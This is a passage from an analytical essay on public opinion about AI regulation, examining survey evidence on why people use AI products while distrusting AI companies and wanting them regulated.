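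Some philosophers would deny that people trust chatbots at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones, who holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including firms and government bodies. Katherine Hawley adds that it is appropriate to feel betrayed when trust is misplaced, but merely disappointed when a shelf gives way. By this distinction, a chatbot that gives a wrong train time disappoints its user, while a company that secretly sells its users' conversations betrays them. Pollsters use the word "trust" in both cases, which may explain some of the apparent contradiction.

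### Critical trust

Researchers who study risk regulation found a similar mix of attitudes in Britain two decades earlier. They call it critical trust, meaning that people rely on an institution while remaining sceptical of it. Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls (2007) set out a model of the idea in *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions*, but the measurements behind it are older.

In July 2002 the polling firm MORI interviewed 1,547 people at home for the University of East Anglia. According to Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low*, about 300 people answered the detailed questions on each of five issues: climate change, radiation from mobile phones, radioactive waste, genetically modified (GM) food and genetic testing. Respondents said how far they agreed with 13 statements about the government's handling of the issue. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation*,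 Poortinga and Pidgeon (2003) then used principal-component analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike.

Poortinga and Pidgeon found that the statements fell into the same two groups for every issue. The first, which they called general trust, covered competence, care, fairness and openness. The second, scepticism, covered claims that the government distorts facts in its favour, changes policies without good reason and is too influenced by industry. General trust accounted for 43% of the variation in the answers and scepticism for 16%, according to Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*. Since a person could score high or low on either, Poortinga and Pidgeon proposed a range of types from full trust to deep distrust, with critical trust where both scores are high. They thought that critical but involved citizens might often suit a functioning society better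 than fully trusting ones.

The wording of the statements may have produced part of this split. The three sceptical statements were the only ones hostile to the government, and the other ten were favourable. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would score high on both scales, and analyses of this kind often separate favourable statements from unfavourable ones for that reason alone. A 2003 survey of 1,363 people about GM food is some evidence that wording doesn't explain the whole split, because a fourth statement, that the government wanted to promote GM food, isn't plainly a criticism and still went with scepticism. Taylor-Gooby's table suggests the distinction was less sharp in 2003 than in 2002, since agreement with the sceptical statements went with lower general trust in 2003 and had almost no relation to it in 2002. He thinks it was, if anything, sharper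 in 2003.

The researchers found that attitudes towards the British government were closer to distrust than to critical trust. Average scores for general trust fell below the midpoint of the scale on all five issues, and scepticism was high. No more than a fifth of respondents thought the government was doing a good job on any of them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, did much better. EHS Today's *Britain's Occupational Safety Agency Trusted as Risk Regulator* (2003) reports that the public saw it as independent of vested interests and trusted it highly, though few people understood its main functions. AI companies have the opposite problem, since people know their work but doubt their motives.

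The 2002 questions about scientists give the clearest evidence that motives affect trust separately from competence. On GM food, 67% trusted university scientists, but only 37% trusted government scientists. Few people can have thought that working for the government makes scientists less skilled, so the 30-point gap must mostly come from doubts about whom they serve. Taylor-Gooby also cites a later survey in which distrust of industry-funded scientists exceeded trust by 33 points.

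People who doubt a promoter's motives have good reason to want someone else in charge of the rules, even if the promoter is the government. *Perceptions and Public Policy* (Pidgeon, 2004) reported that 79% of respondents in the 2003 survey agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food.

### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, commissioned the largest survey to ask Americans about AI companies' power. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025 for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figures were 19% for state and local government, 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent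 experts.

This order reverses the one in Pew's and Morning Consult's polls, where Americans thought worse of the government than of the companies. Those polls were about responsible use and effective regulation, whereas Anthropic asked who should be trusted with the decisions. Opinion may have changed in the months between the polls, but the reversal is what one would expect if people think companies are more capable than the government but still don't want the companies in charge.

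In the same survey, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and a majority in every state. This is weak evidence of support for stricter rules, because someone content with existing law could agree. Majorities wanted more than a minimal government role in only two areas, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), while 49% wanted one in liability for harm. Asked to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44% chose putting safety before growth, 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% chose slowing development.

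Respondents' hopes and fears also fit the distinction between what AI can do and who controls it. Curing diseases was a top-three hope for 48%, while 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half didn't want AI involved in research in their own jobs at all.

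Anthropic ran and paid for this survey and has an interest in the results, because evidence of public support helps its proposal for mandatory independent testing of the most capable models. But it has no obvious reason to understate trust in companies like itself, and Pew and Gallup also found little trust. The 15% trust figure is therefore more dependable than the ranking of policy measures, which depends on which measures Anthropic listed.

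### People who use AI every day

The heaviest users of AI want regulation about as much as everyone else, which suggests that good products don't settle people's doubts about the firms. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and the sample included 2,717 of them. Anthropic reports that they trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the public did, and were much less inclined to want development slowed. But 74% of them wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of the public, and their preferences on particular subjects were nearly the same as the public's. Anthropic doesn't report how much more they trusted AI companies, so it's unclear how far good experience with a product carries over to its maker.

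These users are younger, more urban, better educated and more often male than the public, and nearly two-thirds call themselves early adopters. The 74% is striking because one would expect such enthusiasts to want less regulation. It can't show how the rest of the public would feel after years of heavy use.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a National AI Opinion Monitor survey of 5,154 American adults, completed on 1 August 2026. It found that 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. For each of five kinds of decision (parole, loans, job applications, university places and who gets medical treatment first), fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision with nobody checking it. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI to have no part in it, though 34% would let it assist with hiring. The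 survey also found that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated because of its risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

The questions about decisions are about power that employers, banks and courts might give to AI, so they don't directly measure attitudes to AI companies. They do show that people can find a tool useful but refuse to give it authority over anyone.

*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Respondents said whether they would trust the judgement of an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress more on AI regulation. The public preferred Congress, but daily users preferred the chief executive.

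| Question | All adults | Daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Want government involved in AI (Anthropic) | 71% | 74% (daily at work and at home) |
| Trust an AI chief executive more on regulation (Washington AI Network) | 26% | 44% |
| Trust their member of Congress more on regulation (Washington AI Network) | 34% | 34% |
| Worried about AI (Rutgers) | 50% | 48% |
| Say they understand the basics of AI (Rutgers) | 59% | 82% |
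| Average share of 12 statements about AI judged correctly (Rutgers) | 48% | 49% |

The 44% support for chief executives on regulation counts against this view, which would predict less trust in them on that subject than on any other. But Congress had the same support among daily users as among the public. The executives' extra support among daily users came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. The share who were unsure was 40% among the public but only about 22% among daily users. Good experience of a product does seem to make some people think better of its maker's judgement, without making them less willing to have elected politicians set the rules.

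Daily users are also much more confident that they understand AI, but when the Rutgers researchers tested them, they scored no better than others and about as well as if they had guessed. Using a chatbot evidently teaches people what it can do for them but little about the technology, let alone the company.

### Whether continued use reveals trust

An economist might object that what people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters. By this reasoning, someone who complains about AI companies but uses a chatbot every morning does trust them.

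Mayer and colleagues argue that people often cooperate without trust, for example when they have no alternative. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed Americans said their job requires AI. Taylor-Gooby describes something similar in Britain as "no choice" trust. Among people who left education at about 16, those who trusted the government more on GM food were also more sceptical of it (a correlation of +0.45), while graduates who trusted it more were less sceptical (−0.26). He suggests that less educated people felt they had no option but to trust, though a habit of agreeing with survey statements would also produce a positive correlation.

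Lack of choice can't explain most use of chatbots, however. In the Rutgers survey, 68% of respondents used AI for personal purposes, where no employer requires it and several companies compete. Convenience explains it better. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things".

The objection is harder to answer when people give a chatbot their medical history, because they then depend on the company's honesty as well as its skill. Some of them trust the company, but others may not have thought about the risk. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called this second state confidence, and used trust to mean choosing to act despite a risk one has recognised.

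People's use of a product reveals least about their view of harms that fall on others. Suppose a chatbot is worth $100 a year to each of 200 million users, and each person's use does a millionth of a dollar of harm a year to every user, for example through misinformation. Anyone who stops using it gives up $100 and avoids almost none of the harm. If everyone continues, each person gains $100 and suffers $200 of harm. All of them would be right to keep using the chatbot and to support a rule that removed the harm cheaply, so their use would not show whether they trusted the company.

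### Whether doubts about a firm spread to its products

This view holds only if people's opinions of a product and the firm behind it are at least partly separate, and they may not be. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* reports that, in a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries, trust in AI and trust in the companies behind it were closely related. For *Tangled Webs of Trust*, Hawkins (2024) interviewed people in England about fracking. She distinguishes trust in a regulator's competence from trust in its motives, but concludes that people's trust in officials, institutions and the wider political system can't be separated.

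Trust in a product and trust in its maker can, however, be closely correlated and still differ in level. If everyone trusted a company exactly 30 points less than its chatbot, the correlation would be perfect. The Tampere result therefore rules out only the strong claim that people judge product and firm independently. It is consistent with a large gap, such as the one between ChatGPT's positive score in the United States and the negative score for AI companies.

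### What better products would change

If people want rules because of what firms do with data, jobs and elections, making the products better won't reduce the demand for rules and might increase it, since a more capable system gives its owner more power. American opinion since 2024 is consistent with this. In Pew's surveys, Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% by February 2026, though Pew worded the question differently in the two years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views of AI worsened as use rose.

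But these trends are a poor test, because Americans mostly haven't noticed the products getting better. In 2026, Gallup found that the share of people who thought AI outperformed humans had risen for only one task, helping students with homework or studying, and only from 26% to 29%. The Rutgers researchers also don't report an earlier figure for support for strict regulation. The similarity between heavy users and everyone else remains the best evidence for the prediction.

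A well-publicised repeal of the rules would test this view against the backstop view, which predicts that trust would fall. If people judge products by using them, their trust in the products should hardly change, while their distrust of the firms' power should grow. The two views lead to similar conclusions about products whose quality users can't check. The Next Web (2026) reported from Pew's survey that a fifth of American chatbot users ask for medical advice, and a user may learn that the advice was wrong only years later, or never. For such advice, people need somebody else to vouch for the product as well as the firm.

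## The view that demand for regulation comes from distrust

The simplest explanation for why people want technology firms regulated is that they don't trust those firms. A customer who is sure that a firm will behave well gains little from inspection, which still raises prices and delays products. On this view, trust and regulation are substitutes, so a society with plenty of trust needs few rules. In the product-testing calculation, buyers who were almost certain of a product's quality preferred no test, which supports this view at one extreme.

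If this view is right, the apparent paradox comes from combining people who trust the firms and would leave them alone with people who distrust them and want rules. The two views already discussed both allow for many people who trust a firm's products and also want rules for it. Surveying the same people about both trust and regulation can therefore help decide between the explanations. The answer also matters to companies, because if distrust drives the demand for rules, winning people's trust should weaken that demand.

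### Why people might want rules from officials they don't trust

The best-known case for this view is *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), in which Aghion, Algan and two colleagues compared 57 countries using the World Values Survey. The survey asks people whether most people can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". In countries where more people chose the second answer, entrepreneurs had to complete more steps to open a business legally, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in steps between countries. Distrust of companies gave a similar result. Allowing for income, education and population, a country where an extra 10% of people had no confidence at all in major companies had about 16% more steps.

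They explain this with a model in which families raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. Anyone can start a business, which earns its owner between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Civic owners harm nobody, but each uncivic owner does more harm than even the best business earns, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods. People vote on whether to require permits. The officials who issue them come from the same population as the owners, so a dishonest society has dishonest officials. Civic officials refuse every application because they can't tell which owners will do harm. Uncivic officials sell permits for a bribe of 0.5, the most profitable amount. Civic owners refuse to pay it, and only the better-earning half of uncivic owners will.

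Suppose each uncivic owner does harm worth 1.5. If a share α of people are civic, the average net gain per person is 0.5 − 1.5(1 − α) without permits and −0.375(1 − α)² with them. These formulas leave out a tiny bonus that the model gives civic owners.

| Share of people who are civic | Average gain without permits | Average gain with permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
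| 50% | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.38 |

Voters in this example choose permits when fewer than about 63% of people are civic. That choice then affects how families raise their children. Without permits, civic people earn slightly more than uncivic people because of the bonus. With permits, civic people earn nothing, while uncivic people earn money from both their businesses and bribes. A society can therefore settle into one of two stable states, with either honest people and no permits or dishonest people and heavy regulation.

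The second state explains why people might want rules from a government they distrust, an attitude Aghion and colleagues sum up as "Government is bad, but business is worse." In the bottom row every official is corrupt, yet permits still cut the average loss from 1.00 to 0.38, because the cost of the bribe keeps out half the harmful businesses. Stopping all business would cut the loss to zero, so people want even more control than they have.

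The model's most useful contribution is to help explain why many Americans want more AI regulation from a government they trust less than the companies. But it assumes that even a corrupt official restrains harmful firms. An official who took money from one AI company to keep out its competitors would not protect the public in this way, and the model doesn't account for that kind of corruption.

### Distrustful countries and distrustful people

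Aghion and colleagues also looked at what people wanted, because heavy regulation in distrustful countries doesn't prove that people asked for it. In surveys from the 1990s, about 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans thought the government should control wages by law, compared with fewer than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Within countries, people who distrusted others were more likely to think that competition is harmful and that the government should take more responsibility for people's welfare. These differences remained after the economists allowed for age, sex, education and income.

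The correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold when poor countries are analyzed separately. Aghion and colleagues partly attribute this to formerly socialist countries, which had lifted many controls while people still distrusted one another. They think these countries had not yet reached a stable state. That is plausible, but a model with two stable states and a slow transition between them can accommodate most exceptions. The questions are also only loosely related to AI, since a person who wants the state to set wages may have no opinion on whether anyone should test a chatbot.

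The chapter on trust in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) objects that the economists rely on a correlation between countries at one time, so they can't show whether distrust causes regulation or the reverse. This is true of the comparison of 57 countries. The objection is weaker for the survey answers of individuals within a country, because they all live under much the same rules, but an unmeasured trait could still make some people both distrustful and supportive of government.

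Paolo Pinotti, an economist at the Bank of Italy, suggested in *Trust and Regulation* (2009) that distrust and demand for regulation have a common cause. In his model, societies differ in how many people will harm others for profit. Where more people will, there is more pollution and cheating, people trust each other less, and they vote for more rules. Distrust still leads people to want regulation, but largely because they have noticed a real problem.

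In *Trust, regulation and market failures*, Pinotti (2012) uses this idea to reinterpret the finding that countries with heavier regulation of new businesses also have more water pollution and larger unofficial economies. Pinotti reports that this association, which some economists had taken as evidence that regulation fails or does harm, disappears after allowing for differences in trust. Williamson, Cline and Xiong also conclude that lack of trust, not business regulation, is the main source of market inefficiency. If they are right, a company that wants fewer calls for regulation would do better to behave well than to improve its image, because distrust is partly a response to how firms behave.

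Pinotti's 2009 paper also measures how much a person's distrust affects their demand for regulation. A survey in 32 European countries asked people to place themselves on a ten-point scale between giving firms more freedom and having the state control them more effectively. The odds of wanting more control were about 15% lower for people who trusted others than for people in the same country who didn't. If half of the distrustful people in a country wanted more control, about 46% of the trusting people would too. Distrust has a small effect here, and most of the demand for control would remain if everyone became trusting.

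The effect was about twice as strong in Eastern Europe as in Western Europe, where Pinotti thinks firms did less harm. Among countries with the same income, it was also stronger where officials were less corrupt. This qualifies Aghion and colleagues' account, since distrustful people apparently do care whether the regulator is good.

Not all theorists think trust and regulation must be substitutes. Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2008) built a model of financial markets in which the relationship depends on the value of social capital, roughly the benefit people get from a cooperative community. Where that value is high, regulation replaces trust. Where it is low, the two may grow together, which fits the backstop view. Surveys are needed to find out which case describes AI.

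### What Americans and Germans want done about AI

The best evidence for the distrust view comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, held between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) uses the survey to compare people's trust in AI companies with their support for two kinds of policy. The first would slow AI down through public campaigns or government regulation. The second would ban AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

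People who trusted the companies more supported both policies less. The table gives the relationship in standard deviations, so −0.41 means that a person one standard deviation higher on trust was on average 0.41 standard deviations lower on support.

| What the comparison allows for | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.41 | −0.26 |
| Personal characteristics, trust in government and trust in AI itself | −0.27 | −0.11 |
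| All of these and perceived risk | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Perceived risk is how much people expect AI to harm them, their country or future generations. Adding it to the analysis halved the relationship with support for slowing AI and removed the relationship with support for bans. Perceived risk was also the strongest predictor of support, at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for bans.

The better estimate of the effect of distrust depends on why people see AI as risky. Some may think it dangerous because they distrust the companies that build it. In that case the second row is the better estimate, and the third leaves out part of the effect. Others may fear the technology first and blame its makers afterwards, which would make the third row better. A single survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

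The questions also overlap. One of the three items in the trust measure asked whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, and anyone who says no comes close to saying that AI is dangerous. Bullock and colleagues add that the survey's focus on risk and safety may have influenced people's answers.

People who trusted government more were also more likely to support both policies, with associations of 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans in the fullest comparison. People who expect a regulator to be competent therefore ask more of it, as we would also expect if the backstop view were right.

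In Germany, distrust had a different effect. König, Wurster and Siewert (2023), in *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*, asked 1,025 adults about the transparency and energy use of AI assistants. Respondents rated three soft measures (information, labels and positive incentives) and three hard ones (negative incentives, legal standards and bans). Soft measures scored 3.9 out of 5 for transparency and 3.8 for energy use, while hard measures scored 3.5 and 3.6.

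König and colleagues found that people who distrusted technology companies were less willing to rely on soft rules but no more eager for hard ones, though the researchers had expected them to prefer hard rules. The reluctance about soft rules makes sense if people trust a label only as much as they trust the company that prints it. Support for all the measures taken together had no consistent relationship with trust in technology companies. Trust in government and parliament made no difference either, and the strongest predictor of support for any kind of rule was concern for future generations.

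The German researchers had submitted their paper by June 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents can have used anything like today's AI assistants. The result still matters to companies that hope for gentle regulation, because they may lose public support for it if they lose the public's trust.

### Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study

The largest test of the distrust view is also the least favourable to it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 online survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and it was above the midpoint of 4 in every country.

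People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.133 points higher on this scale than people with low trust (standard error 0.080), after controlling for country, perceived risk, knowledge of AI, ideology, trust in government and personal characteristics. The difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.10), although Lundgren and Tallberg mark it as if it were in their table. If distrust were a major source of demand for regulation, the difference should be clearly negative, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.29, so any negative value is likely to be very small.

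Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a second version of the analysis, which predicts whether someone agreed at all that AI requires regulation (a score of 5 or higher). The coefficient for high trust is 0.262 (standard error 0.116, p ≈ 0.02), which means the odds of agreeing were about 30% higher among people who trusted technology firms. They describe trust in firms as unrelated to support for regulation, which is fair for the first version but not for the second. The safest reading is that people who trust technology firms want AI regulated at least as much as people who don't.

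The rest of the study is an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. As a result, differences in how often people chose a proposal show how much each feature affected their choices.

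A proposal was 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. It was 2.9 points less likely to be chosen if firms wrote the rules, and 2.9 points more likely if the rules were international. The purpose of the rules therefore mattered about four times as much as who wrote them. By these figures, national safety rules written by technology firms would win about 53% of their comparisons, and national innovation rules written by governments about 44%. This is hard to reconcile with distrust of firms being the main motive, since distrustful people should care a great deal about who writes the rules.

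The averages conceal large differences between countries:

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Effect of aiming at safety (points) | Effect of firms writing the rules (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | −10.5 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | −5.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | −2.8 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | −5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | +2.6 |
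| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | +3.0* |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | −1.6* |

*Not significant at the 5% level.

China has the highest support for regulation and the strongest preference for government over firms, but almost no preference for safety over innovation. Many Chinese respondents may understand regulation as the state directing the industry's growth, which a person who trusts technology firms could favour. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. Americans preferred government rules by only 2.8 points, as one might expect of people who think poorly of both government and firms.

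Trust does seem to affect who people want to write the rules. Respondents with high trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for government than those with low trust, though they still slightly preferred it. Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned this comparison and present it as exploratory. Like the German survey, it suggests that trust in firms affects what form of regulation people want more than whether they want any.

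The timing of the questions weakens this last result. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in technology companies after the experiment, when respondents had already read about job losses, biased policing and attack drones and had made nine choices. Someone who had repeatedly picked government over firms might have reported less trust in firms to be consistent, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The question about whether AI requires regulation came before the experiment, so the experiment can't have affected the answers. But if the experiment changed people's reported trust more or less at random, it would have made any relationship between trust and the belief that AI requires regulation harder to detect.

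### Why the studies disagree

In the American survey, people who trusted AI companies more tended to be less supportive of restricting AI, while the seven-country study found no such relationship. The most likely reason is that the questions differed. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing or banning AI, which someone who trusts the companies would see as stopping good work. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, which could mean anything from a labelling rule to a licence. A person who trusts a company to build a good medical chatbot has no reason to want it banned, but may well want someone to test it.

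Perceived risk explains less of the disagreement between the two studies than it might seem to. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for it, and doing so in the American survey halved the relationship between trust in technology firms and support for slowing AI. But in the seven-country study, the correlation between trust in the firms and support for regulation was only +0.04 without any controls, so there was hardly any relationship for perceived risk to explain. In both studies, people who distrusted the firms also saw more risk in AI (trust and perceived risk had a correlation of about −0.4), so the difference in results must come mainly from what people were asked to support.

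The mix of countries could also matter. Only about a seventh of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were American, and their estimate for trust is an average over all seven countries. It could be that distrust leads Americans to want regulation, while people in China who trust firms also tend to trust the state and support rules. These two patterns would partly cancel out in the average. In the pooled data, people who trusted technology firms did tend to trust their government (a correlation of 0.44). Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, which would create a small positive relationship between trust and support for regulation, like the one Lundgren and Tallberg found. Bullock and colleagues reduced this problem for the policy of slowing AI by including a statement that opposed regulation.

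These correlations allow a rough estimate of how many Americans both trust the technology sector, as 63% do, and think AI rules won't go far enough, as 41% do. If the two attitudes are unrelated, as they nearly are in the seven-country study, about 26% of Americans hold both. Even if they are as strongly opposed as trust and support for slowing AI were in the American survey, with a correlation of −0.41, about 16% do, or one in six. Both estimates are rough because they apply correlations from one set of questions to percentages from another.

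## The view that poll answers about regulation mean little

A sceptic would doubt the assumption behind all the explanations so far, that people who tell a pollster they want technology regulated have thought about it and want something in particular. "Regulation" sounds like safety and order, and respondents don't have to give up any money or services to approve of it. Few people know which rules already exist, so they can hardly say whether there should be more. In the Rutgers survey, Americans did about as well as guessing on statements about AI, and they probably know even less about AI law. When they vote, they think about prices and jobs. If the sceptic is right, there was never much of a paradox, because people really do trust the products and mostly say they want rules because it seems the polite answer.

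If poll answers mean little, AI companies have little reason to worry about majorities of 60% or 70% for regulation. Each of the sceptic's arguments has some truth, but they apply much more to some polls than to others.

### Agreeing with whatever the pollster reads out

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The bias could matter a lot in polls about regulation, since several of them measure agreement with a statement. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation". The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 58% of Americans agree that the government should strictly regulate AI.

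A poll in which 58% of people agree that the government should strictly regulate AI could reflect an almost even split in opinion. Suppose 15 in every 100 people agree with any statement, and the other 85 give their real opinion. Only 43 of those 85, just over half, need to favour strict rules for the total to reach 58%. If the pollster had instead read out that the government should *not* strictly regulate AI, 57% would have agreed with that.

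Pollsters can measure the bias by reading opposite statements to two random halves of a sample. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that the AIMS survey included some reversed statements but didn't vary the wording systematically, because that would have made the survey too long.

Answers in the seven-country study may also reflect acquiescence. Respondents rated each imaginary proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular kinds, such as rules written by technology firms, averaged above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulating AI, but people who give any proposal a mildly favourable rating would produce the same result.

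Acquiescence can't explain most of the American results, however, because many American pollsters offer a choice of answers instead of a statement to agree or disagree with. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little, 8% too much and 26% about right.

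The answers also depended on what people thought of AI. Among those who expected it to have a very negative effect on the country, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. People answering at random, or out of politeness, would not have differed so much.

In the seven-country study, support for regulation rose with education and with knowledge of AI. By contrast, survey researchers usually find that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, is strongest among people with less schooling. The result also weakens the claim that people want rules only because they are ignorant, though people can know about AI without knowing the law.

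*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) argues that people judge whether existing policy is adequate before they ask for legal requirements. It uses a Bayesian network, a model of which survey answers help predict others, and finds that support for legal rules depended heavily on whether people thought European Union regulation was appropriate. I would expect that link even if nobody had read the regulation, because the two questions are nearly the same.

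### What people would give up for rules

A poll answer means more when the question mentions what people would have to give up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people for Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Support for international cooperation on AI fell by more than a quarter, from 47% to 34%, when cooperation would require the United States to cede control. The question was about cooperation with other countries, not regulation in general, but the result is a good example of how easily support for an appealing idea can weaken.

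Fathom also tested support for principles for a good future with AI by telling people about trade-offs such as liability risks for companies and higher costs for taxpayers. It says that child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards stayed at the top. Fathom works for better AI governance and would like that to be true, but it also reported the fall in support for cooperation, which suggests it wasn't hiding awkward results.

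Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American strength in technology. Given a choice, 80% of respondents preferred keeping the rules on safety and data security even if that meant slower progress, 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

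That is a huge margin, but people may not see slower development as a drawback. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Gallup's question offers the 64% a choice between two things they want, rules and a slower pace, and two things they don't.

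The choice between rules and speed is a real test only for the 36% who don't think AI is moving too fast. Even if everyone in the other 64% chose rules, another 16% of the public must have chosen them too, which is 44% of the smaller group. At most a quarter of that group chose speed. This calculation is rough because it combines two polls taken in different years, but it suggests rules are fairly popular even with people who don't think AI is moving too fast.

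The Gallup result still partly supports the sceptic. The question was about *maintaining* rules, and hardly anyone was unsure, even though an American company could release a chatbot without any agency's approval. Many respondents were probably supporting rules they assumed existed.

Competition with China is a harder test of support for regulation, because 79% of Americans in the Gallup survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that, in April 2026, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to accept that trade-off.

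People's preference for safety is milder when they compare whole proposals. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans chose a proposal aimed at safety about 58% of the time and one aimed at innovation about 42%. Careless answers pull such figures towards 50%, and who wrote the rules also affected the choice. Even so, the gap is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, probably in part because Gallup put "safety" and "security" on one side of the question and "reducing rules" on the other.

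None of these questions is about whether people would pay more for a chatbot or give up a feature they like. Fathom's question about the cost to taxpayers comes closest. So the polls show that people will accept a slower industry, and perhaps a weaker national position, in exchange for rules, but not what they would give up themselves.

Support for regulation is also consistent across parties and pollsters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling group, but other pollsters got similar results. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California (USC).

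| What people chose | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
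| Government is doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, October 2026) | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |

Every row shows a majority in every group. The smaller differences between groups are less reliable, since independents are 19 points above Republicans in one poll and 5 below them in another. The 11-point difference between the second and last rows does not establish a rise during 2026, because different teams drew the samples. Navigator's polling is better evidence of a trend, and it shows a 6-point rise since December 2025.

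Heavy users answered much like everyone else, as they did in Anthropic's survey. In the USC poll, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little. In Navigator's poll, 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation.

Agreement between the parties could reflect how little they have fought over AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, and 24% said "about the same" on AI regulation, the most for any issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start from the observation that AI has not become strongly polarising. The bipartisan majority is real, but it has not yet faced much opposition, and Republican support might well fall if party leaders campaigned hard against AI rules.

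### Rules from a government people don't trust

The best evidence for this view may be that people want rules from a government they don't trust to write them. The Pew Research Center found that people had little confidence in the government to regulate AI, and they don't trust the political parties much either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

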